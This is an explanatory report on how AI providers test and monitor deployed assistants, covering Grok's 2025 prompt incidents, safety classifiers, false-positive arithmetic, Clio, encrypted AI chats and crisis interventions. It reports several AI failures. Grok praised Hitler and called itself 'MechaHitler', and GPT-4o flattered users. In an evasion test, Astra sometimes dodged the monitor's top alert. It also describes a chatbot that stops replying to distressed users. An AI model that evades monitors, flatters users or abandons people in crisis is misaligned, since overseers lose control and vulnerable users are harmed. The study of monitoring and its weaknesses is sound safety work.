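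A test on any of the 99 quiet days would find nothing, however large it was. More conversations add little information when they all depend on the same conditions, so a provider learns more by testing on different days, after each change to the instructions, and with varied tasks. Test questions that are near-copies of each other also add little. In Kaur's example, a test made up of families of 25 similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, gives only as much information as a test with about 29% as many independent prompts. With the same grouping and correlation, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones.

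A backup check can also fail for the same reason as the system it checks. Suppose an agent drafts emails and a second check catches the bad ones, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, a bad email gets through once in 10,000 tries. If the same hidden fault causes both to fail, one gets through once in 100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example to show that average success rates for individual steps can't establish the risk of a whole sequence. A provider that has the same model check its own work under the same instructions should expect some shared failures.

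### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Grok answers X users who tag it in public posts, so failures that affect many of its users at once have been unusually visible. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt for these replies to direct a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about a baseball player's salary or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that these replies continued for a few hours.

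xAI, the company that ran Grok at the time, called the change unauthorized. It said that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised stronger checks, public copies of its prompts and a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

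Less than two months later, it happened again for a different reason. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, a software update unexpectedly added old instructions to the ones Grok was using. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). KEYT reported that users could still talk to Grok in a private tab after xAI froze the public account.

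xAI apologized and said it had found the cause by experimenting with the instructions. It blamed three lines, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like an engaging human. Together, xAI said, they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

None of those lines was an instruction to praise Hitler, and a reviewer could easily have approved them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Reading a new prompt is therefore a poor substitute for testing it. The July fault depended partly on what people had already written, so a test on polite threads might have missed it. A few ordinary questions would probably have revealed the May fault,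 since it appeared even in answers about baseball.

xAI doesn't seem to have said how many replies either fault affected. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a failure rate for either incident, or compare them with a normal day.

### Repairing every conversation at once

There is a good argument that sharing one model makes a service safer, because the provider can correct its instructions once for everybody. A call centre with a bad script has to retrain all its clerks, and some will keep using the old one. An AI provider can also return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. Both Grok faults ended within a day. *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (OECD, 2026) reports that xAI also fixed a fault that made Grok send users gibberish in August 2026.

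How much this helps depends on how many people use the service before the repair:

messages exposed = messages per day × days until the repair.

Suppose a call centre handles 50,000 calls a day and takes ten working days to replace a bad script. The script could affect 500,000 calls. The AI service in the earlier example handles 500 million messages a day, so a fault that lasts 16 hours could affect about 333 million. To limit the fault to 500,000 messages, the provider would have to notice it, find its cause and repair it in under a minute and a half.

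Most of that time probably goes on noticing the problem and deciding what to do, because changing a prompt is quick. xAI said it saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating at once, but the fault lasted 16 hours from the start of the update, until about 3 p.m. Switching off replies before investigating would have spared users several hours of bad ones. A provider can decide in advance who may switch the system off and what evidence they need.

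A central fix is itself a change that reaches every user, and it may not last. The May incident followed one in February, when a prompt change briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed an employee and reversed the change. The safeguards that xAI promised in May did not prevent the July failure.

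Some effects of a fault also remain outside the provider's control. About a week after the July incident, people who asked the new Grok 4 for its surname could get "MechaHitler", because Grok searched the web and found the meme about its own earlier posts. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said it had adjusted the prompts again. In March 2026, X was investigating more racist posts by Grok, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Those posts may have had a different cause, so the July repair may have worked, but it didn't solve the wider problem.

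The argument for central repair is strongest when a fault is obvious and its effects are reversible, as with Grok's posts, which thousands of people could see and X could delete. A personal agent works mostly in private, so each owner sees only her own case and may take it for a one-off mistake. Rare faults are also hard to find among millions of normal conversations, even with automatic monitoring. Correcting the prompt doesn't unsend an email or recover money the agent has spent. If a dot books a dentist appointment for the wrong day, its owner may not find out until she turns up a week later. By then, at 500 failures a day, the same fault would have happened about 3,500 times.

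## Detecting harmful conversations among millions

No provider can have people read every conversation, so automatic checks screen them first and pass a small share to human reviewers. The checks look for users who are in danger or trying to do harm. With personal agents, they also look for things the assistant did without its owner's permission. A full system checks each message, then the whole conversation, then several conversations or accounts together. Human reviewers then examine what was flagged, and the provider takes some kind of action.

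OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings. It treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection, so that other safeguards can limit the damage when monitoring fails.

### Checks on each message

The basic tool is a classifier, a model that sorts messages or conversations into categories such as harmful and harmless. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) mentions two simpler tools, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files.

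GPT-6 Astra, the model that dots launched with, has a two-part check for help with biological, chemical and computer attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how a fast classifier first identifies messages on those topics. A slower model, called a safety reasoner, then determines what kind of help the reply gives and blocks it if the risk is too high. For some higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If they detect a pattern that suggests harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply until a separate check clears or blocks it.

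The fast classifier saves a lot of computing because the safety reasoner only reads a small part of the traffic. But the reasoner can't catch a harmful message that the classifier fails to pass on.

A message check can also miss a harm that has no category. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) reviewed 174 published categories from 17 safety systems and benchmarks. They found that 104 describe what the model writes, 25 describe what the user intends, and only 15 concern the user's own situation or the AI's effect on them. The other 30 were too vague to sort. None covered a user who reveals that somebody else is hurting them.

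In the paper's example, a child asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Six public chatbots each received five test messages of this general kind, and none of the 30 replies asked the sort of open question that child interviewers recommend. The chatbots did better when a child reported the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret. All six refused to help keep the secret. The test was small, and a company may have categories that it hasn't published.

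But adding a category would cause many false alarms. Children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", and Egal and Taskin point out that a classifier sensitive enough to find the real disclosures would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints.

### Checks on the whole conversation

Some signs of danger are worrying only in combination. Many people sleep badly for a week, but someone who has also stopped eating properly and is avoiding friends may be seriously depressed. If they mention each sign in a different message, a system that scores messages separately could give all three a low score.

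*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how much this affects models' replies. The researchers worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. Each scenario used the same everyday conversation, in which the user asks for help with things like cooking and replying to a friend. The researchers then added five signs of distress, such as "sorry slow, not sleeping well". One version had all five in the user's 21st message, and the other spread them over messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

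Two of the support workers decided how strongly the model should respond to the 21st message. The scale ran from not acknowledging the distress, through suggesting or urging support, to setting the task aside and dealing with the person's safety first. When they disagreed, the researchers used the weaker of their answers. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations, including some with no signs of distress.

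| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the signs were spread out. Despite their low scores, the models didn't always ignore the user. GPT-5.5 at least suggested some support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but the support workers wanted something stronger in eight of the nine scenarios.

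A Claude model graded the replies and could conceivably have favoured other Claude models. One of the researchers graded 80 replies separately and agreed closely with it, so bias probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A more important limitation is that the researchers tested the models without a system prompt, reasoning, memory or separate safety classifiers. ChatGPT as people use it may do better. The experiment is still strong evidence that a model can respond well to a clear statement of distress and poorly to the same facts spread over a conversation.

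A monitor for a personal agent also has to check the agent's actions. OpenAI has a second model review Astra's reasoning and actions along with the text of the conversation. This model looks for signs that the agent is doing things such as sending private data or deleting files without permission, and it can pause the conversation. The check runs while the agent works, so the agent may already have sent an email by the time the monitor flags a problem.

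The agent could also hide its actions. OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to evade monitoring in the dots setup. A sensitive monitor designed for the test caught nearly every attempt when it had the full record of the agent's actions. The production system was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that pages the security team.

### Joining conversations and accounts

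A person may mention a plan to hurt someone in one conversation, then ask an innocent-sounding question in another a few days later. OpenAI introduced safety summaries for such cases, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or harm to others. A specially trained model writes them only in rare, serious situations, and the system keeps them for a limited time, according to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). The system card for Astra describes what appears to be the same safeguard under the name "safety context", which combines safety signals from several conversations.

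In OpenAI's tests on difficult cases that spanned multiple conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The company didn't give the starting rates. If these are relative improvements, 39% could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, or from 10% to about 14%.

The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which can affect later conversations. A note can also end up on the wrong person's account, like the crash diet that the dot saved as its owner's. If her son texted the dot about hurting himself, the system might treat her with unnecessary caution and have no note about him when he uses his own phone.

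Providers also look for patterns in an account's activity over time. If an account repeatedly asks for help with chemical or computer attacks, OpenAI can give it a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. The company can also make the model more cautious for that account. Someone who spreads the requests over several accounts is harder to catch, unless the provider can link the accounts.

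Detecting harmful conversations is harder when another company runs the assistant. Suppose a startup offers a texting service that uses OpenAI's model, and sends all its customers' messages through one business account. OpenAI lets the startup attach a safety identifier to each request to distinguish its customers. Without it, OpenAI may know that someone using the service is asking for dangerous help but be unable to tell who. Some software also sends every request separately, with no lasting label to link it to the rest of the conversation. OpenAI's agent monitor can still check these requests, but it can't join them into one history or automatically pause the conversation.

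### How many users show signs of distress

The best-known figures on how common such conversations are come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025).

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

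Some users are in more than one row. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to estimate how often each problem appeared in ChatGPT traffic. It called the analysis initial and warned that the numbers could change materially as its methods improved. The announcement doesn't include the detection system's error rates or the number of conversations covered.

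NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the suicide figure in August 2026, applying it to 900 million users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. With ChatGPT's more recent count of 1.2 billion weekly users, the result would be 1.8 million. That assumes the share has stayed the same for a year while the user base grew and the models changed, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, but the figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) cover time spent and breaks taken.

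A missed case can be very serious, because the person may not have told anyone else. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at 29. Neither her parents nor her therapist had known how bad things were. Months later, a friend found that she had been confiding in ChatGPT.

### Why most flags are false

The base rate, b, is the share of users who have the problem. Recall, r, is the share of those users whom the system flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of all other users whom it flags. Precision is the share of flagged users who have the problem.

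Among N users, Nb have the problem, and the system correctly flags Nbr of them. The other N(1 − b) don't have it, and the system wrongly flags N(1 − b)f of those. So

precision = br / [br + (1 − b)f].

N cancels out, which means that precision doesn't get worse as a service grows. The number of false flags does.

At OpenAI's 0.15% base rate for suicidal planning, a service with 100 million weekly users would have 150,000 true cases a week. A system with 90% recall would flag 135,000 of them and miss 15,000. If it also flagged 1% of the other 99.85 million users, it would add 998,500 false alarms. Only about 12% of the roughly 1.13 million weekly flags would be correct.

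At five minutes per flag, review takes about 94,500 hours a week. That requires 2,360 people each reviewing for 40 hours, with no time for breaks, training or difficult cases. For 1.2 billion users, it would require about 28,000 reviewers.

The next table keeps recall at 90% and changes the other two numbers.

| Base rate | False-positive rate | Flags per week | True flags | Full-time reviewers |
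|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 1% | 1,133,500 | 12% | 2,360 |
| 0.15% | 0.1% | 234,850 | 57% | 490 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1,008,900 | 0.9% | 2,100 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 108,990 | 8% | 230 |

Reducing false positives improves precision far more than raising recall does. Raising recall from 90% to 99% in the top row would find 13,500 more people in danger, which is well worth doing, but precision would rise only to 13%. The bottom rows are closer to what we would see for rarer problems, such as users planning an attack.

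A provider can reduce false positives by running a second check on everything the first one flags. If the second check also has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, only about 10,000 false positives remain and precision rises to 92%, but the two checks together find only 81% of true cases. Their mistakes are unlikely to be unrelated, however. For example, both models could easily flag a song lyric about death. If the second check clears only half of the false positives, precision is about 20%.

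The same arithmetic makes the base rate itself difficult to measure. In the main example the system flags 1.13% of users, although only 0.15% have the problem. An analyst who knows both error rates can work backwards:

b = (share flagged − f) / (r − f).

With a false-positive rate of 1%, this gives the correct 0.15%. If the false-positive rate is instead 1.1% and the system flags the same number of people, the result is 0.04%, about a quarter of that. OpenAI similarly warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change its own estimates.

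### Human review

When OpenAI's automatic systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff read it in context. According to OpenAI, the staff can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules or pass the case on for a more detailed review. They also consider whether the user may be about to commit violence.

Reviewers get tired and disagree with each other. If 12% of flags are correct, a reviewer dismisses about seven out of every eight, which makes it easy to dismiss a correct one too. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were desirable.

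Scult and colleagues describe a system meant to use reviewers sparingly. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers its clients an AI coach to use between sessions. The coach held 352,649 conversations over ten months. Each client message goes to two models at once, one that writes the coach's answer and one that only assesses safety. If the safety model finds a mild concern, the coach checks how the client is doing and suggests help. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides when the coach can resume.

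Another model later scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians first read the conversations with safety alerts, then more of the low-scoring and unusually long ones, plus a random sample of unflagged conversations. They found that the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services, and the company adjusted it. They also found that the coach agreed too readily with clients' complaints about other people, partly because it retained so much of what the client had said, so the company shortened its memory.

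Clinicians confirmed problems in the conversations flagged for low quality about four times as often as in the unflagged ones. That shows the scores are useful for deciding what to read first, but it doesn't show that they find most of the problems. If the model flags a share q of all conversations, a fourfold difference implies

recall = 4q / (1 + 3q).

If the model flagged 10% of conversations, it would find only 31% of the poor ones. The paper doesn't report what share of conversations the model flags or what share of the poor ones it finds. Three of its five authors work for Grow Therapy and the other two have ties to it, so an independent evaluation would be valuable. The coach has an advantage over a general assistant because every client already has a therapist whom the system can notify.

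The random sample of unflagged conversations is important because reviewers who read only flagged ones never learn what the system missed. The sample has to be large. In the example with 100 million users, the 15,000 missed cases are among almost 99 million unflagged people, so a reviewer who checked 10,000 of those people at random would find one or two cases.

A model can check a much larger sample. When OpenAI monitors its own agents for misbehaviour, it sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screening to a more careful AI reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. In the example, a 5% sample would contain about 750 of the missed cases. The AI reviewer would also overlook some of those, so the estimate of recall would probably be too high.

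### Acting on a flag

How precise a system needs to be depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose it responds to all 1.13 million flags by making the assistant more careful and mentioning a crisis line. About a million people get a suggestion they didn't need, which may be annoying but does little harm. Banning them would be outrageous. It makes sense to take mild steps automatically at a low threshold and require a human decision before anything severe.

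OpenAI bans users for serious violations, tries to stop them from opening new accounts and lets them appeal. In a small number of cases it contacts the police or a family member.

Acting on a correct flag can still make things worse. Egal and Taskin note that the classifiers they examined exist to block, filter or refuse. If a child reveals abuse and the system responds by blocking the message, she may conclude that she shouldn't have mentioned it.

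The action may also come too late. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media published results from testing ChatGPT's version for teenagers with more than a dozen accounts, according to Geo News. Alerts about conversations on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often arrived late or not at all, and they came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media said some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Either way, a system that needs weeks of evidence before it sends an alert will miss a crisis that develops within days.

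### Finding patterns nobody was looking for

The checks so far look for harms that somebody has already described. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find the others. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explained how it groups conversations by subject without anyone having to read them:

1. A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
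2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A method called k-means sorts them into groups. It picks a set of central points, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group and repeats.
4. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and summary. Another model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
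6. The system arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew, and it put 94% of them in the correct category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, a service with 50 million conversations a day could process each day's conversations for roughly $24,000.

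Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation revealed the network, because a request for a web article full of keywords is ordinary, but hundreds of nearly identical requests from different accounts are much more suspicious. Anthropic's staff also compare Clio's groups of similar conversations with the scores from their usual classifiers. If a classifier flags most of a harmless group or misses most of a harmful one, it needs adjusting.

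Clio is a poor tool for finding one person in danger. It deliberately discards small groups of conversations, so it can miss a new kind of harm until enough people have experienced it. Sampling makes this worse. If 1,000 of a service's 50 million daily conversations share a fault and Clio processes a random 100,000, the sample will contain about two of them, which is too few to form a group.

The privacy protection can also fail. Using a local copy of the system and invented medical conversations, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker can make the summaries reveal another user's details by planting conversations of their own. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it presented a pilot that lets outside researchers study its data. An audit for that pilot didn't identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that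 it didn't consider this kind of attack.

### What phone calls and short texts take away

The tests by Peart and colleagues and by Egal and Taskin used typed messages. On a phone call, a text classifier depends on a transcript, and transcripts contain errors. If the software gets one word in 20 wrong, a ten-word sentence has about a 40% chance of containing a mistake. Many mistakes are harmless, but one misheard sound can turn "I can't go on" into "I can go on". Transcripts also leave out crying, slurred speech and long silences, so the provider has to analyse the audio to detect them.

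Calls also leave very little time for checking. When Astra's safety system holds back a reply in an app, the user waits a moment for more text, but a caller hears silence and may think the line has gone dead. Text messages allow more time because people don't expect an instant answer, and a provider can run even its slowest check before answering an email.

Text conversations are hard to monitor because messages are short and threads have no clear end. "Can't do this anymore" could refer to a job, a diet or suicidal thoughts, and the message that explains it may be three weeks old. The provider has to decide how much of the thread the monitor should read each time. In the conversation that Peart and colleagues designed, a monitor that read only the user's last ten messages would receive just two of the five signs of distress. A longer history costs more to process and includes more old material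 that could cause false alarms.

Linking conversations is straightforward for a dot because its text thread belongs to an account. It is harder on an open phone line, where a shared landline combines a family's problems into one history and a person who calls from two phones looks like two people.

Review also takes longer if the transcript is unreliable and somebody has to listen to the recording. At 25 minutes a call, the 1.13 million flags in the example would need about 11,800 reviewers instead of 2,360. By the time a reviewer listens, the caller has usually hung up. During the call, the assistant has to say a crisis line's number aloud, and the caller may not write it down, while someone who gets the number by text can tap it right away or return to it later.

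Clio's method probably also works less well on these channels. A single text thread might cover a dentist's appointment, a birthday present and a divorce, and a one-line description could easily leave out the divorce. A provider could split the thread by day or by subject before grouping, but then many of the pieces would contain little more than "ok thanks". A new phone line may also have so few callers at first that Clio would discard most of their groups as too small.

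## Encrypted conversations and the decision to intervene

Classifiers and reviewers need readable text, but some providers now promise that their staff can't read users' conversations. That protects people who ask an AI about an illness or a debt, but it also limits what the provider can do when someone is in danger.

### Why encryption works differently with an AI

When two friends message each other on WhatsApp, end-to-end encryption keeps even WhatsApp from reading what they say, though the company can tell that they are in contact.

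In a conversation with an AI, one end is a model on the provider's computers, and the model needs the words in readable form to answer them. Encryption in transit still keeps out the phone carrier and anyone listening on the network, but the provider normally controls the computer that decrypts the messages, so it can read and store them. A company could truthfully call this end-to-end encryption because the company is one of the ends.

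Running the model on the phone would avoid the problem, but the most capable models are too large for that. Meta instead runs the model on servers designed to keep out its own staff.

### Meta's Private Processing

Meta announced the system in Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), at first for summarizing messages and suggesting replies. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, explains the design in detail. Suppose a man wants to ask about a lump he has found:

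1. His phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a real WhatsApp user without revealing which one.
2. The phone sends the request through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request, and it removes the address before passing the request to Meta.
3. Meta's system picks a server without knowing who is asking. A dishonest employee therefore can't easily send one person's messages to a machine they have tampered with.
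4. The server proves to the phone which software it is running. This proof is called attestation.
5. The phone and the server agree on a key that nobody else has. The phone sends the question, the model answers, and the answer returns in encrypted form.
6. The server keeps nothing. It has no database, so the phone has to send the earlier part of the conversation again with every new message.

Attestation starts when the server is switched on. An AMD security processor calculates a fingerprint of the server's software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. When the phone connects, it sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report that ties together the fingerprint, the random number and the server's encryption key. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip and that the random number is the one it just sent, which rules out an old report.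 It also checks that Cloudflare, an outside company, has recorded the fingerprint in a log that Meta can add to but not edit. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing further.

This shows that the phone is connected to a known version of the software, which approved researchers can inspect, but not that the software is free of bugs. NCC Group (2025), a security firm that reviewed the message summaries, cautioned that its review was time-limited and that no such review could be exhaustive.

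Meta also acknowledges weaknesses in the hardware. AMD doesn't promise protection against some attacks that infer secrets from how a chip uses its memory. When several of the Nvidia chips work together, the link between them is unencrypted, though Meta argues that it is too fast to tap with equipment now on sale. Web searches leave the sealed environment as plain text, but without the user's identity. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each message to five queries, but a single query can still contain a name and a diagnosis. Users can turn web search off.

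Outside researchers can check that Meta isn't reading the man's question, but they can't inspect the models or their system prompts, which Meta keeps private. They would have to test the model to find out what Meta has told it to do if he says he wants to die.

### Incognito Chat

On 13 May 2026, Meta used this system to launch Incognito Chat, a private mode for talking to Meta AI in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. The server doesn't save the conversation, and the messages disappear from the user's side by default, according to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026). Incognito Chat handled only text at launch. Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026) quoted Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, calling it the first major AI product with "no log of your conversations stored on servers".

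The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, objects that evidence of harm disappears along with the messages. MyJoyOnline explained that if someone died after using Incognito Chat, neither the family nor Meta could recover the conversation to see whether it had contributed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that what people ask an AI should stay private, but that users are trusting it a great deal not to lead them astray.

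If Sophie Rottenberg had confided in Incognito Chat instead of ChatGPT, her friend would have found no conversations after her death, and her parents might never have known that she had confided in an AI. WhatsApp can produce a report of what a user sent to Private Processing, but the report is off by default and leaves out messages that are no longer available.

Meta answers that its safeguards work inside the conversation. According to Good Morning America, Cathcart said the chatbot will steer the user towards helpful information if it can, then refuse to answer, and eventually stop interacting. He also said it would err on the side of refusing. That is reasonable when someone asks how to make a weapon, but an AI that stops replying to a suicidal person could be one more rejection, and no one else will know it happened.

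According to the white paper, some of the models in the system may classify messages, and Meta can't see the results. The system also hides how much traffic goes to these classifiers, because the amount could reveal what they found. A classifier can therefore change the AI's answer, but it can't alert a human reviewer. Because the phone resends the current conversation, the safeguards can still detect signs of distress that build up over many messages. If the person starts a new chat the next day, the safeguards no longer have the earlier messages.

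The case for this kind of privacy is still strong. A stored conversation can leak, and a court can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. Disappearing messages may also protect a woman planning to leave a violent partner who checks her phone. Some people will ask for help only if they're sure nobody will find out.

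Meta could answer much of the objection without reading anyone's messages. It could let outside clinicians test Incognito Chat with invented users in crisis and publish the results. It could also count how often the chatbot offers a crisis line, since the design already lets some totals leave the sealed servers. These measures would show whether the safeguards generally work, though they wouldn't help a family find out what happened to their daughter.

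Users also have to trust Meta to keep offering the feature, which attestation can't guarantee. Tech Times noted that five days before the launch, Meta had removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages, although it had promised since 2019 to expand encryption.

A personal agent would be much harder to run this way. Meta's white paper dismisses the risk that a malicious message could trick the AI into leaking data, because features built on Private Processing share nothing with outsiders. An agent such as Muse has to remember its user and send emails to other people, so this reasoning wouldn't apply.

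### Checking text that staff can't read

OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar problem with business customers. Some hospitals and banks will use a model only under zero data retention, meaning the provider deletes each request after answering it. The provider can still run a classifier on each request, but it can't compare requests made days apart. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives OpenAI's example of a possible attack, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks what the company's security tools can detect.

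In August, OpenAI announced its solution, Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the content stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI's automatic systems look for patterns across it. If they find one, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. OpenAI also planned a version that stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

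A customer who thinks a flag is wrong can check the conversations in its own records and choose whether to show them to OpenAI. Appeals are awkward because an honest hospital may have to reveal the private records it was trying to protect, while a dishonest customer can choose which conversations to show. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI's announcement gave few details on how it would handle false positives. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, lists appeals among the problems that such designs still have to solve.

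The promise has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and its staff review them, because US law requires it to report such material. According to OpenAI's current developer documentation, the company can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for certain models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must warn the customer in writing, and its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

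Outsiders had little way to check any of this when OpenAI announced it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* pointed out that a promise to keep employees from seeing the data does not cover the company's software. The software has to decrypt the text to scan it. Neither company had said exactly what counts as unsafe or published an independent audit. OpenAI's documentation now cites a technical white paper on the system, which should help, though it is the company's own description of its design and not an independent audit.

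Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept everything that customers send to its most capable models for at least 30 days, including from business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, which include Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule on the grounds that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. A small group of approved staff can read content that the automatic systems flag, and each time they do, it is recorded in a log they can't alter.

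Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic then announced a compromise that lets businesses keep the data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans the data and sends any flags to the customer. Until this system is ready, eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero data retention.

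| Service | Where the text is kept | What the AI company's staff can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Incognito Chat | Only on the phone, until it disappears | Nothing about any one conversation |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's own storage | The category and severity of an alert |
| Anthropic's standard rule | Anthropic's or a cloud company's servers, for at least 30 days | The text, if it is flagged and an approved reviewer opens it |
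| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud storage | No human review by Anthropic is required |

The two companies now have much the same plan for businesses, which seems sensible for detecting computer attacks because a bank has security staff who can investigate an alert. The plan is less suitable for helping someone in crisis. If a small startup runs a texting service on one of these models, an alert about a suicidal user might go to a company of five people who are all asleep.

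These arrangements don't cover ordinary users. Axios reported that Private Safety Processing isn't available on OpenAI's consumer plans, and Anthropic already kept conversations from its own consumer plans. OpenAI can therefore still review what someone texts to their dot, and it has to decide what to do if the text is alarming.

### What a provider can do after a flag

The mildest response is to show the person a crisis message with a phone number. This requires no human decision and works even in Incognito Chat, but the person can ignore it, and nobody else knows to check on them.

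Human review comes next, but the reviewer needs readable text and time.

OpenAI also lets adults name a trusted contact, another adult it may alert if the user seems at risk of self-harm. Particle's *OpenAI Rolls Out Trusted Contact Alerts for At-Risk ChatGPT Users* reports that the contact has to accept an invitation and that either person can withdraw at any time. If ChatGPT detects signs of self-harm, it warns the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and shows links to professional help. Trained reviewers then look at the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they are worried enough, they notify the contact by email, text or a message in the app, without revealing what the user said.

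This is a good compromise, because the user chose the contact in advance and a sister or friend is much less frightening than the police. It also avoids part of the location problem, since a friend usually knows where the person lives. But it helps only people who set it up, and those who feel most alone may have nobody to name. An hour is also a long time in an emergency. A caller to the ChatGPT phone line has no account, so there is no contact to notify.

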